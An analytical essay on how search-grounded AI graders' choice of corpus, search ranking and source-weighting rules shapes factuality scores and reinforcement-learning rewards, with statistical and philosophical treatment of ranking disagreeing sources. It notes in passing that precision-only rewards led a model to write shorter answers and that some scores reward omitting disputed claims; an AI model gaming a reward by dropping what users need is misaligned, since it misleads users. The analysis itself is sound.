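# How the choice of trusted sources shapes search-grounded AI grading

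## How a search-grounded grader works and where source choices enter

Search-grounded grading scores an AI system's answer by checking it against retrieved documents. It applies mostly to large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and write text in reply to a prompt. Such a model can answer many questions from what it absorbed in training (its parametric knowledge), but it also makes things up in the same confident prose. Checking by hand is slow and expensive. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers about $4 per biography to check machine-written biographies against Wikipedia. Developers therefore often use a second model, the judge, which reads the answer together with the evidence and produces a score.

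Developers use these scores to compare models and to train them through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, the grader gives each one a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones and fewer like the low-scoring ones. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard formulation, in which the algorithm maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the model's original behaviour. In the paper's set-up, the model never sees the evidence, so the choice of which documents the grader may read affects the model only by slightly raising or lowering the reward.

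### From an answer to a score

*FactSearch* (Fang and Mackenzie, 2026) describes a checker whose stages are typical. A language model first breaks the answer into atomic claims, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information. It writes two search queries for each claim, since a single query is more likely to bring back one-sided evidence. The program sends the queries to several search engines and collects snippets from the results. The judge reads each claim alongside its snippets and labels it factual or not factual. The score is the share of claims labeled factual.

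Their demonstration uses a short answer which states that Jupiter is less dense than Saturn. The answer then gives densities of 1.33 grams per cubic centimetre for Jupiter and 0.69 for Saturn, which show the opposite. The program extracts five claims, rejects the claim that Jupiter is less dense, and scores the answer at 60%.

Most search-grounded graders are based on a formula from Min and colleagues, which divides the number of claims in an answer that a knowledge source C supports by the total number of claims in the answer. Because the score is defined relative to C, changing C can change the score of the same answer without either score being a mistake.

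The proportion of supported claims works badly as a reward on its own, because an answer with one safe fact scores as well as an answer with fifty correct ones. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained on factual precision alone learned to write shorter, less detailed answers. Their reward adds two terms to the proportion, one that grows with the number of supported claims and one for whether a judge prefers the answer to a reference model's answer. Chen, Asai and colleagues don't split the answer into claims. Their judge compares the whole answer with up to eight passages and looks only for contradictions. The reward is 1 if it finds none and 0 if it finds any.

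If the documents don't mention a claim, the formula of Min and colleagues counts it against the answer, but the contradiction check doesn't.

### Comparison with a gold reference

The other route measures how well the model's answer matches a gold reference, an answer stored in a dataset that the grader treats as correct, so it needs no search during grading. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research*, a survey of AI research agents, describe the simplest versions: exact match, which gives 1 only for an identical string, and a score for overlapping words. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient Rubric-Based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs*, point out that exact match rejects correct answers that are worded differently and can't handle long answers. Many developers therefore have a judge compare meanings instead.

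For long answers, Ma and colleagues store a list of facts rather than a single reply. Their pipeline searches a large collection of web pages for passages relevant to the question. A language model then extracts from these passages statements of about 10 to 20 words, merges near-duplicates, and marks each one "vital" or "okay". The reward is the weighted share of these statements that the judge finds in the answer.

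Grading against a stored answer is quick and repeatable, but it still depends on the sources that a person or model read earlier when writing down the right answer. Someone who later sees only the score and the stored answer can't tell which sources those were.

### Support and truth

Support means agreement between a claim and a given source. Min and colleagues stated explicitly that they measured support, not truth in general. They consider a statement true or false only relative to a chosen source that the system's users trust. Their formula assumes that nobody could reasonably debate whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because the pair meets these conditions reasonably well, and they warned that the method does not apply to debatable facts or to sources that often conflict.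 *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, restates these assumptions.

Even in biographies, a claim can be marked "not supported" without being false. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims from the search-based assistant Perplexity that annotators had given this label. Wikipedia directly contradicted 13 of them. Another seven could be judged errors only by reading the whole page, often because it left out something it should have included if true, such as an actor's gifts to charity. Three were annotators' mistakes. In one case Wikipedia was inconsistent. A table gave a film-maker one award for a film, the running text gave him several, and the annotators went with the table. The sample is small and comes from one system, so the proportions shouldn't carry much weight, but it is enough to show that "not supported" covers false claims, unrecorded claims and claims on which the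 source is inconsistent.

The training papers are mostly careful about this in their definitions. Chen, Asai and colleagues call their reward a proxy for true factual correctness. That qualification tends to be dropped later, when the result is reported as a "hallucination rate".

### Where someone chooses

The **corpus** is the body of documents the judge can search, and changing it can change a comparison between two systems. *LLMpedia* (2026) compares an encyclopedia of the same name, written from a language model's parametric knowledge, with Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, on the subjects of 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles. With Wikipedia as the evidence, the judge marked 86.0% of LLMpedia's claims true and 79.1% of Grokipedia's, a gap of 6.9 points. With web pages as the evidence, the figures were 76.3% and 73.4%, so LLMpedia stayed ahead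 but the gap shrank to 2.9 points. The share of claims marked false hardly changed in either comparison. Nearly all of the change came from claims the judge could not verify because the corpus lacked the evidence.

A grader reads only the top search results, so much of what counts as evidence depends on how the search engine ranks them. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), a check on 100 subjects found that 20 retrieved web documents held 55% of the information in 50 documents and 41% of that in 200. Many graders read fewer than 20. Chen, Asai and colleagues, for example, use cached evidence from at most ten pages per question. Fang and Mackenzie object that commercial search services have opaque ranking policies and may return different results depending on the time, location or software version. Their own system combines five engines on a server that the user controls. This makes the settings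 visible, but the results still depend on those engines' rankings.

Tests of judges often skip evidence selection by giving the judge passages that annotators have already picked. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) measures the effect of this step by having the same model judge the same claims twice, once using the evidence annotators selected and once using the full evidence store.

The wording of the query matters too. To build their cache, Chen, Asai and colleagues searched Google with what they call the ground-truth response to each question, and used the pages they found to judge every answer the model wrote. This is sensible because it is likely to find relevant pages, but on a contested question it would probably also favour pages that share the ground-truth response's position.

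**Blocked and preferred domains.** A designer can exclude websites, restrict the search to an approved list, or give some publishers more weight. Doing none of these is also a choice, because it leaves the decision to the search engine. Chen, Asai and colleagues define their evidence as a store of "reliable documents", and in training those documents are pages from a Google search. Fang and Mackenzie leave weighting sources by reliability to future work.

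When Wikipedia, news outlets and academic databases conflict, FactSearch marks the claim as not factual. Fang and Mackenzie defend this by arguing that accepting a fabrication does more harm than rejecting a true claim, and that a flag prompts a person to look further. This defence is reasonable when a person reads the result, but during training no one looks further and the flag only lowers the reward. A contradiction check like the one Chen, Asai and colleagues use also favours rejecting claims if the judge follows its instructions literally, because one contradicting passage is enough for a score of zero.

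**The date of the evidence.** Live search results change quickly. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) repeated its searches for 2,000 questions on two standard question sets about three months after the first run. The overlap between the old and new top-three lists, measured as shared pages divided by all pages in either list, averaged 0.30 on one set and 0.24 on the other when rank counted. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citations in search-based assistants, warns in its documentation that rerunning its collection script would produce different responses for the same reason. A stored cache avoids this drift by fixing the evidence at one date, which the designer has to choose.

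Traditionally, human annotators label a small set of top-ranked passages and build the gold reference from those. Ma and colleagues criticise this practice because it misses valid facts that the first search ranked low. They instead have a language model decide which passages fit the question, which facts to extract and which of those facts are vital. A fact marked "okay" counts for less in the reward than one marked "vital", so this labelling is an editorial judgement about what a good answer must contain.

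Some evidence suggests that these choices have large effects on scores compared with the effects researchers usually try to measure. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained one base model with five published methods for improving factual accuracy and scored the results on a common benchmark. Changing the evidence source, the judge, or the number of facts that counts as a complete answer moved the scores more than any of the training methods did.

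### A worked example

Suppose a user asks about a medical screening programme on which two health authorities give different advice. The model writes two answers, P and Q, with ten claims each. Eight claims are undisputed and appear in both answers. The other two, on the starting age and how often to repeat screening, conflict because P follows one authority and Q follows the other. Corpus A contains the advice that P follows, and corpus B contains the advice that Q follows.

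| | Corpus A: P | Corpus A: Q | Corpus B: P | Corpus B: Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims supported | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Score minus group mean | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Divided by the spread | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| All-or-nothing score | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The difference between the scores under corpus A is (8 + 2)/10 − (8 + 0)/10 = 0.2. The eight shared claims add equally to both scores, so they don't affect the difference. If the judge had rejected three of them, the scores would be 0.7 and 0.5, still 0.2 apart. A score of 1.0 means that all ten claims were grounded, but the training signal that separates P from Q comes entirely from the two claims on which the authorities disagree.

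The next step depends on the algorithm. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common choice, compares each answer with the others in its group. In the version that Shi and colleagues give, it subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of the spread. Here the mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the answers receive +1 and −1. (The sample standard deviation would give ±0.71, but nothing else would change.) A gap of 0.02 between the scores would also have produced +1 and −1. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) notes that with two answers in the group, this division keeps only the sign of the difference.

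Some developers, including Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, subtract the mean but skip the division, so a gap of 0.2 would stay at ±0.1. A question on which ordinary errors separate the answers by 0.6 would then push the model three times as hard as the screening question. With the division, both would push it equally hard.

With larger groups, the division also makes the pressure fade more slowly. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the large-group limit for pass-or-fail rewards. If a share p of the answers pass, the pressure is proportional to √(p(1−p)) with the division and to p(1−p) without it. When 95% of the model's answers already side with the corpus, the pressure is about 44% of its strength at an even split with the division, and 19% without it.

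An all-or-nothing score widens the gap between the two answers before the algorithm processes their scores. The two contradicted claims lower Q's score from 0.8 to 0, although its other eight claims are fine. All-or-nothing scoring protects against this problem only when the corpus also contradicts a claim that both answers share, because both then get 0 and the dispute has no effect.

The rule for handling disagreement between sources can also change the outcome. If the corpus contains both authorities' pages and the grader marks conflicting claims as not factual, as FactSearch does, P and Q tie at 0.8. A third answer that leaves out the starting age and the interval makes eight claims, all supported, and scores 1.0. The rule favors neither authority, but it gives the highest score to the answer that omits what the user most needed to know.

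The example is a limiting case, because real answers to the same question also differ in plain errors, which can easily outweigh two disputed claims. If P had made three such errors, it would score 0.7 under corpus A and still rank below Q. How often disputed claims decide the order in practice is an empirical question.

### Settled, contested and fast-changing questions

For most settled facts, the choice among competent sources matters little because they agree. A grader using either corpus would reject the same false claim and rank the answers in the same order. The repeated searches in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* are consistent with this. Most of the retrieved pages had changed after three months, yet the judge's error rate stayed below the target that the researchers had set using the earlier evidence. The questions came from TriviaQA and HotpotQA, which consist largely of stable encyclopedic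 facts, so the result is little evidence about other kinds of questions. Undisputed but obscure facts are a partial exception, since a thin corpus may not mention them and some graders count a claim as failed when they find no evidence for it.

A question is contested when informed people or recognised institutions answer it differently. Retrieving more documents doesn't help much, because a larger sample tends to contain the same disagreement. The judge needs a rule for choosing between sources, whether a designer wrote it or the judge learned it in training. Any such rule is a source ranking, and on contested questions it can determine which answer gets the positive score.

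Fast-changing questions, whose correct answers change within the life of the dataset, create the same problem across time instead of across institutions. Ma and colleagues give the example of a question about the iPhone 17 Pro's camera put to a corpus that predates the phone. A search would return passages about earlier models that look relevant but aren't. Their pipeline discards passages that fail a date check. This protects the reference when the pipeline builds it, but a grader that still uses the stored facts a year later will mark down a model for giving the newer, correct answer.

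## Why ranking disagreeing sources requires a prior belief

A grader that finds two conflicting documents needs some idea of how reliable each one is. One approach is to collect what many sources state on many questions and infer from their agreement which ones tend to be right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, did this for patient records, estimating each observer's error rate even when the true answer was unknown. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) covers the wider field of truth discovery, which resolves conflicts between data sources by estimating the reliability of each. These methods can work well, but in the simplest case they provably need an assumption from outside the data.

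### Two explanations for the same answers

Suppose every question has a true yes-or-no answer, and source i is right with a fixed probability aᵢ on every question, independently of the other sources. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2013) studies this version of the Dawid and Skene model. The likelihood is the probability of the observed answers given the true answers and the accuracies. It is a product in which each right answer from source i contributes a factor aᵢ and each wrong answer contributes 1 − aᵢ.

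If we reverse every true answer and replace each accuracy aᵢ with 1 − aᵢ, the likelihood doesn't change. An answer that was right contributed a factor of aᵢ. It is now a wrong answer from a source with accuracy 1 − aᵢ, so it contributes 1 − (1 − aᵢ) = aᵢ. An answer that was wrong likewise keeps its factor of 1 − aᵢ. If the model also has a prior probability π that a true answer is yes, replacing π with 1 − π gives the two explanations the same likelihood after averaging over the unknown true answers.

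For example, if three sources have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, the first two agree on 74% of questions (0.9 × 0.8 for both right plus 0.1 × 0.2 for both wrong), the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Sources with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree at the same rates. Collecting more answers gives more precise estimates of these rates but cannot show which set of accuracies is the true one.

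The data settle almost everything else. Let θ = 2a − 1, so that θ is 0 for a source that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect source. Two sources then agree at a rate of (1 + θ₁θ₂)/2, and the three rates above give the products θ₁θ₂ = 0.48, θ₁θ₃ = 0.32 and θ₂θ₃ = 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives θ₁² = 0.64, so θ₁ is either 0.8 or −0.8, and the data don't determine which. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016) states that the solution is unique when at least three sources carry some information and their average reliability is better than chance.

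The problem is worse with only two sources, and many real disputes are between two authorities. If yes and no are equally common, the sources' answers determine only the product θ₁θ₂. For example, an agreement rate of 74% fits accuracies of 90% and 80%, 80% and 90%, or 98% and 75%. Even someone who is sure that both sources are more accurate than chance can't tell from their answers which is better.

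Knowing how often the true answer is yes would also break the tie. A source that answers yes 74% of the time is 80% accurate if the true answer is yes for nine questions in ten, and 20% accurate if it is yes for one in ten. Gao and Zhou try to estimate that share from the data, but their equation has two solutions that add up to 1. Depending on which solution they use, their procedure converges to the true answers or to the exact opposite. To choose between them, they end by reversing every answer if the estimated average accuracy is at or below one half. Without further assumptions, their proof that errors shrink exponentially as sources are added covers only the distance to the truth or to its opposite, whichever is smaller. To guarantee convergence to the truth, they have to assume that average accuracy is slightly above one half.

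*On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists the usual assumptions: every source is right at least half the time, the sources are right at least half the time on average, or one named source is. These assumptions can give opposite results, even though they sound similar. Suppose a government agency agrees with one newspaper on 34% of disputed claims and with another on 26%, while the newspapers agree with each other on 62%. One solution gives the agency an accuracy of 90% and the newspapers 30% and 20%. The mirror solution gives the agency 10% and the newspapers 70% and 80%. Someone who assumes the sources are right at least half the time on average picks the second solution, where the average is 53% rather than 47%. Someone who assumes the agency is right at least half the time picks the first. If each claim is equally likely to be true or false beforehand,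 their answers differ on every claim. Neither solution fits the assumption that every source is right at least half the time.

The model also assumes that each source is equally accurate on every question. *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (2016) calls this a very strong structural assumption. An agency might be excellent on inflation figures but poor on forecasts. Accuracy estimated mostly from easy questions may also be a poor guide to accuracy on disputed ones.

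### From accuracies to a verdict

Once someone has supplied the accuracies, Bayes's rule determines how to combine the sources. Start with the prior odds of yes, multiply by a/(1 − a) for each independent source that says yes, and divide by a/(1 − a) for each one that says no. Taking logarithms turns this into a weighted vote in which each source has the weight

w = ln(a/(1 − a)).

A source at 50% gets no weight, and one below 50% gets negative weight, so its yes counts as evidence for no.

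Suppose an agency says yes and two independent newspapers say no, and the designer assumes that each newspaper is 70% accurate. Each newspaper then has a weight of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847, for a combined weight of 1.695. With even prior odds, the answer is yes if the designer assumes that the agency is 90% accurate, which gives it a weight of 2.197, and no if the designer assumes 80%, which gives it a weight of 1.386. The answer changes at the accuracy a where a/(1 − a) = (0.7/0.3)² = 49/9, so a = 49/58, or about 84.5%.

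The documents are the same in both cases, and only the designer's opinion of the agency has changed, from very good to good. Few people could justify choosing one figure over the other. The prior odds matter too. A designer who rates the agency at 80% but starts out thinking the answer is 58% likely to be yes would also side with the agency.

As the accuracy assigned to a source approaches 100%, its weight grows without limit. A source at 99% outvotes five independent newspapers at 70% but loses to six, while a source at 100% outvotes any number of sources below 100%. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, warn against assigning accuracies very close to 0 or 1 for this reason. Few graders contain explicit weights like these, but a grader that reads only Wikipedia, or that compares answers with a gold reference, in effect gives that source a weight no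 other source can match.

### Sources that copy

The calculation treats the newspapers as independent. If the second one reprints whatever the first one prints, the reprint would have appeared whether the story was true or false. It therefore has zero weight as evidence, although it is exactly as accurate as the original. The calculation then favors the agency at 80% as well.

| | Newspapers independent | Second newspaper copies the first |
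|---|---|---|
| Total weight for no | 1.69 | 0.85 |
| Probability of yes, agency at 90% | 62% | 79% |
| Probability of yes, agency at 80% | 42% | 63% |
| Accuracy the agency needs to win | above 84.5% | above 70% |

*Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, cites the premature obituary of Steve Jobs as an example of false information spreading between web sources.

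Often nobody knows whether one source copied another, and a copier may still do some reporting of its own. Dong and colleagues therefore multiply a source's weight by 1 − cP, where P is the probability that it is linked by copying to a source already counted, and c is the probability that a copier copied any given item. With c at 0.8 and P at 0.4, the second newspaper keeps 68% of its weight. The newspapers then total 1.42, which narrowly outweighs an agency at 80%. If P rises to 0.5, they total 1.36, which is less than the agency's weight.

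Dong and colleagues estimate P by looking for shared mistakes. Accurate sources agree on true answers whether or not they copy, but two independent sources rarely make the same mistake. If each source errs 20% of the time and there are ten equally likely wrong answers, independent sources will share a wrong answer on 0.4% of questions. If one copies 80% of its answers from the other, they will share a wrong answer on about 16%, forty times as many. Shared right answers rise only from 64% to 77%. A shared mistake is much weaker evidence of copying on a yes/no question, because there is only one wrong answer. The same formulas then give 4% for independent sources and 17% when one copies.

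Detecting copying requires knowing which answers are mistakes, which is what the method is meant to find out. Dong and colleagues therefore use the current guess about the truth to estimate copying, then use that estimate to update the guess, and repeat. In their example, five sources list the employers of five database researchers. One source is right about all five. Two others copy from a third, with some changes, and this group causes a simple majority vote to get three of the five researchers wrong. The algorithm starts by assuming that every source is 80% accurate. After one round, it estimates the accuracy of the fully correct source at 0.52 and that of the three linked sources at 0.53. By the eleventh round, the correct source has risen to 0.97, the linked sources have fallen to between 0.21 and 0.40, and the algorithm identifies all five employers correctly. Dong and colleagues note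 that without the copying analysis, the method would have rated the copied source and one of its copiers as the most accurate and reinforced their errors.

This success still depends on assuming that each independent source is more likely to give the true value than any particular false one. On a yes/no question, that means being right more than half the time. With ten equally likely wrong answers, a source can err up to 91% of the time and still meet this condition. The paper's general formula for a source's weight is ln(na/(1 − a)), where a is the source's accuracy and n is the number of wrong answers. A source that is right 30% of the time therefore has a weight of −0.85 on a yes/no question, but +1.46 when its errors are spread evenly over ten wrong answers. Agreement on an exact figure or a name is therefore better evidence than agreement on yes or no, provided that the sources don't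 share a popular misconception.

### Novices and experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asks whether a layperson can have good reason to trust one rival expert over another without becoming an expert. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals and credentials from third parties, signs of bias, and track records. A source rating is a third-party appraisal, and close agreement between rating lists doesn't by itself show that the lists are right.

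Most of this evidence helps only someone who already believes something about how it relates to truth. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The gap shows that the two groups differ, but to conclude that the company-funded studies are less reliable, a reader also needs the sensible prior belief that money distorts judgement in the sponsor's favour.

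Goldman gives a proof about agreement that matches the copying calculation. Suppose expert X believes a claim, H. What the novice learns from a second believer, Y, depends on the probability that Y would agree with X if H were true, divided by the probability that Y would agree with X if H were false. A disciple who believes whatever his guru believes is certain to agree in both cases, so the ratio is 1 and the novice learns nothing more. The same holds for a follower who agrees with X 80% of the time whether or not H is true. Y adds support only if he was more likely to agree if H was true than if it was false, for instance because he ran his own experiment or tested X's reasons before accepting them.

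Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind this argument is not true in general, and that the formal proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. One possible exception is a follower who is good at choosing whom to follow. If a careful newspaper reprints only agencies that it has vetted, the reprint is some evidence of the agency's accuracy. A reader can account for this by raising the agency's assumed accuracy in the weighting formula, rather than by counting the newspaper as another independent witness.

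Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more optimistic about what laypeople can do. She proposes that they judge expertise, honesty and responsiveness to criticism, and then check whether the trustworthy experts agree. She ranks expertise from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to active researchers and leaders in the field, and gives steeply increasing weight to testimony near the top. She advises laypeople to suspend judgement until a consensus exists.

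Anderson tests the method on climate change, using only what someone with a high-school education could find in the first results of a Google search. The first permanent result was Wikipedia, which led to a survey in which 97% of actively publishing climatologists agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming. The case is persuasive, but it depends on a prior belief that Google's ranking, Wikipedia's editing rules and peer review are reliable guides to whom to trust. Anderson gives reasons for relying on Wikipedia, including its self-correction and its ban on original research, but these are reasons for trusting a source ranking, and a reader who rejected all three institutions could not begin to apply the method.

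Anderson also reports evidence that people apply such criteria unevenly. Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people the photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed climate authors. When an author described global warming as a high risk, 89% of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values accepted the author as a trustworthy expert, compared with 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values. When the same author described the risk as low, 51% of the first group and 86% of the second did. The credentials were the same in both cases, so participants were partly judging the experts by their conclusions. Annotators and developers who draw up lists of trusted sources could do the same without noticing.

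*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes between assessing a disputed issue and assessing the people who testify about it. Goldman's novice can't assess the issue itself, but an AI judge has parametric knowledge and may use it to decide which document looks credible. This resembles what Goldman, following the philosopher Philip Kitcher, calls direct calibration, in which a scientist rates colleagues by comparing their views with his own. The judge's starting point, however, comes from whatever texts and feedback shaped the model. Experiments are needed to establish how judges behave in practice, including how they respond to repetition.

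### Track records and the circularity objection

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, but he also raises an objection to them. To count how often an expert has been right, the novice has to know the right answers, which by definition he doesn't. If he takes them from another expert, he needs a reason to trust that expert, and so on. A developer who rates publishers by how often they agree with fact-checkers faces the same regress, because the developer also needs a reason to trust the fact-checkers.

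Goldman replies that only experts can answer some questions at first, but everybody can answer them later. In 2000, ordinary people couldn't say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. Similarly, a car owner who can't diagnose a fault can tell whether the car starts after a mechanic has worked on it. When someone repeatedly gets such questions right, particularly ones with many possible answers, luck becomes a poor explanation. The novice can then place some trust in people the proven expert has trained or recommends.

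In the statistical model, a few checked outcomes are enough to choose between the two mirror solutions. If a source gets nine out of ten checked yes/no predictions right, that record is 9⁸ (about 43 million) times as likely with an accuracy of 90% as with an accuracy of 10%. Finer distinctions require many more checked outcomes. Estimating an accuracy of around 85% to within 2.5 percentage points at 95% confidence takes roughly 780 checked questions. In the example of the agency and the newspapers, the verdict depended on whether the agency's accuracy was above or below 84.5%, and few institutions have hundreds of independently checked answers on the kind of question in dispute.

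The symmetry argument therefore doesn't show that all source rankings are equally arbitrary. In the three-source example, it leaves only two possible sets of accuracies out of infinitely many. One of them requires the best source to be wrong nine times in ten, which a few ordinary checks would expose. Assuming only that the third source beats chance is enough to choose between the two sets. It gives accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, which ranks the third source last. Agreement between sources with separate methods and different interests is another reason to prefer one prior over another, because such sources would share a mistake only by coincidence.

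These reasons are weaker when the outcome never becomes visible, or when a source's record comes from a different kind of question. The earlier medical screening disagreement may be an example of the first case. Follow-up studies can check each authority's predictions of deaths and false alarms. But if the authorities agree on those predictions and disagree about how many false alarms are worth one prevented death, no later observation will show that either is right, and the accuracy a in the formula has no clear meaning for that part of the dispute.

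## What published graders say about which sources count

A grader needs a prior belief about which sources to trust in order to rank sources that disagree. In most published designs, that belief comes from a few lines in the methods section or an appendix that name the search engine, describe a good source, and sometimes set a rule for when two documents conflict. These lines are good evidence of what the designers intended but weaker evidence of how the grader behaves, and in a few cases the designers' own results show that it behaves differently than intended.

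### Instructions to human labelers

In *WebGPT*, an early example from OpenAI, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with quoted references. Human contractors compared pairs of answers, and a reward model learned to predict which answer they would prefer. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. The reward model did not search the web itself, so its only sources were the references that the answering model had collected.

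The model could use anything Microsoft's Bing search returned, except pages from Reddit and Quora. Nakano and colleagues excluded those sites to stop the model from copying answers, since most of the questions came from a Reddit forum, not because they thought the sites unreliable. They partly credit Bing's filtering for the model's preference for reliable sources.

The labelers rated the trustworthiness of the references behind each answer, marked how well each claim was supported, and then gave an overall preference. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Judging a claim to be common knowledge requires no source and depends on what the labeler already believes. Nakano and colleagues did not ask labelers to find out whether claims were true, which would have been "difficult and subjective". The paper's summary of the procedure leaves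 out the trust scale and links to a longer instruction document. Nakano and colleagues call the rating of sources one of several difficult judgement calls and say they don't expect everyone to agree with it.

Little of this work reached the model directly. For most of the project, the trust ratings were optional nine times out of ten, and training used only the overall preference, reduced to better, worse or equal. When Nakano and colleagues also had the reward model predict some of the other annotations, its accuracy didn't improve significantly. The model had to infer any ranking of sources from the overall preferences of 56 contractors, five of whom supplied about half the data. Pairs of labelers agreed 73% of the time.

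The result fell short of the instructions. When asked whether making a wish in a dream works, the system replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues report that it sometimes quoted highly unreliable pages, and they warn that their procedure encourages a model to pick references that labelers will find convincing, even when those references misrepresent the overall evidence. A more capable model would presumably be better at finding such references.

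For a separate comparison with Reddit's top-voted answers, they hired new contractors, removed the citations and gave much shorter instructions. These contractors used a search engine to check any claim that wasn't obvious to them. Under the instructions, an answer to a fast-changing question counted as correct if it had been accurate at some point in the previous ten years, so Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden were all valid answers to a question about the current US president. This rule avoids marking an answer down because of when the question was asked, but it also gives outdated answers full credit.

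### From Wikipedia to Google results

Later graders replaced the labelers with a language model. FActScore, from Min and colleagues, has no rule for conflicting evidence because it treats Wikipedia as consistent. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, also checks claims one at a time, but it gets its evidence from Google Search, so it can cover subjects beyond biographies.

*FactAlign* (2024), a paper on training models to write more factual long answers, used SAFE with a Wikipedia search instead of Google because of limited resources. It reports that this made very little difference. The number of claims marked "supported" correlated at 0.93 with the count from the original SAFE, and the number marked "not supported" correlated at 0.82.

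The correlation of 0.82 for rejected claims leaves about a third of the variation unexplained (1 − 0.82² = 0.33). Longer answers also tend to contain more claims of both kinds, whichever source the judge reads, which probably raises both correlations. The questions came from LongFact, a set of prompts that GPT-4 wrote about particular objects in 38 topics, where serious disputes between sources are probably rare. The test supports swapping the corpora on questions like these but provides little evidence about contested ones.

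In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) kept Google as the search engine but changed which claims get checked. They noticed that SAFE and FActScore extract everything in a text, including opinions, personal anecdotes and statements like "3.2 is a number". Their metric, VeriScore, extracts only claims that describe an event or state that someone could verify. It then uses each claim, word for word, as the search query.

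VeriScore's judge sees the title, snippet and link for up to ten search results. The links identify the sites, but the definition of support gives no site more weight than any other. A claim counts as supported only if the results back every part of it and none contradicts any part. If some results support a part and others contradict it, Song and colleagues class the claim as inconclusive. They merge "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into a single "unsupported" label, so a claim that only one page contradicts gets the same score as a claim that every page contradicts.

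Before the labels were merged, three annotators checked 320 claims against the search results. They judged 176 supported, 9 contradicted, 128 inconclusive because evidence was missing, and 7 inconclusive because the evidence conflicted. About 89% of the unsupported claims therefore failed for lack of evidence and about 5% because of a conflict, so the conflict rule seldom mattered on ordinary questions.

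I would expect a higher share on contested questions.

The claims in this sample came from sources such as biographies, history answers and chatbot conversations. Searching for a claim's exact wording is likely to return pages that repeat it.

VeriScore's final score combines precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports, with recall, the number of supported claims divided by a target K and capped at 1. Song and colleagues took this formula, called F1@K, from SAFE. As long as the number of supported claims S doesn't exceed K, it simplifies to

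F1@K = 2S/(C + K),

where C is the number of claims in the answer. With K at 20, an answer with 18 supported claims and two on which sources conflict scores 36/40, or 0.90. Deleting the two disputed claims raises the score to 36/38, or 0.95. The recall term discourages short answers, but because it counts only supported claims, it gives a model no reason to keep disputed ones.

*Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main metric, with GPT-5 as the judge. Its appendix on metrics describes the evidence only as coming from "a search engine". Song and colleagues set the target K to the median number of claims extracted from the answers in a domain, but the 2026 paper uses the median number of supported claims, so changing the corpus can change K as well as the score.

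*VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster successor to VeriScore, adds a requirement that people should be able to check a verifiable claim against reliable external sources, and gives Wikipedia as the example. VeriScore labeled the training and test data for VeriFastScore, so VeriFastScore probably treats conflicts the same way.

### Three scores for the same evidence

*DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades the output of deep research agents, which are AI systems that search the web and write long reports. The researchers, most of whom work at Amazon Web Services, argue that a judge without search tools can't tell whether a fluent, well-cited report is out of date or wrong. They therefore give the judge the same kind of tools as the agents it grades.

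DREAM's factuality check starts by extracting the 30 most important claims in a report. For each claim, a language model writes neutral search queries. If the report claims that inflation dropped to 2%, for example, the query asks for the current inflation rate, which should bring back evidence on both sides. The model then goes through the results twice, once for passages that support the claim and once for passages that contradict it. A judge reads both sets and chooses one of four labels. The score is

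F = (supported + 0.5 × partially supported) / (supported + partially supported + contradicted).

Claims with mixed evidence are labeled "partially supported" and earn half a point, while those with too little evidence are labeled "unverifiable" and excluded from the calculation.

Suppose an answer makes ten claims, and the sources agree with six, conflict on two and don't mention the other two. VeriScore's precision is 6/10, or 60%. DREAM's factuality score is (6 + 1)/8, or 87.5%. The contradiction check from Chen, Asai and colleagues gives 0 if its judge follows the instructions literally. None of these scores depends on which source is more reliable.

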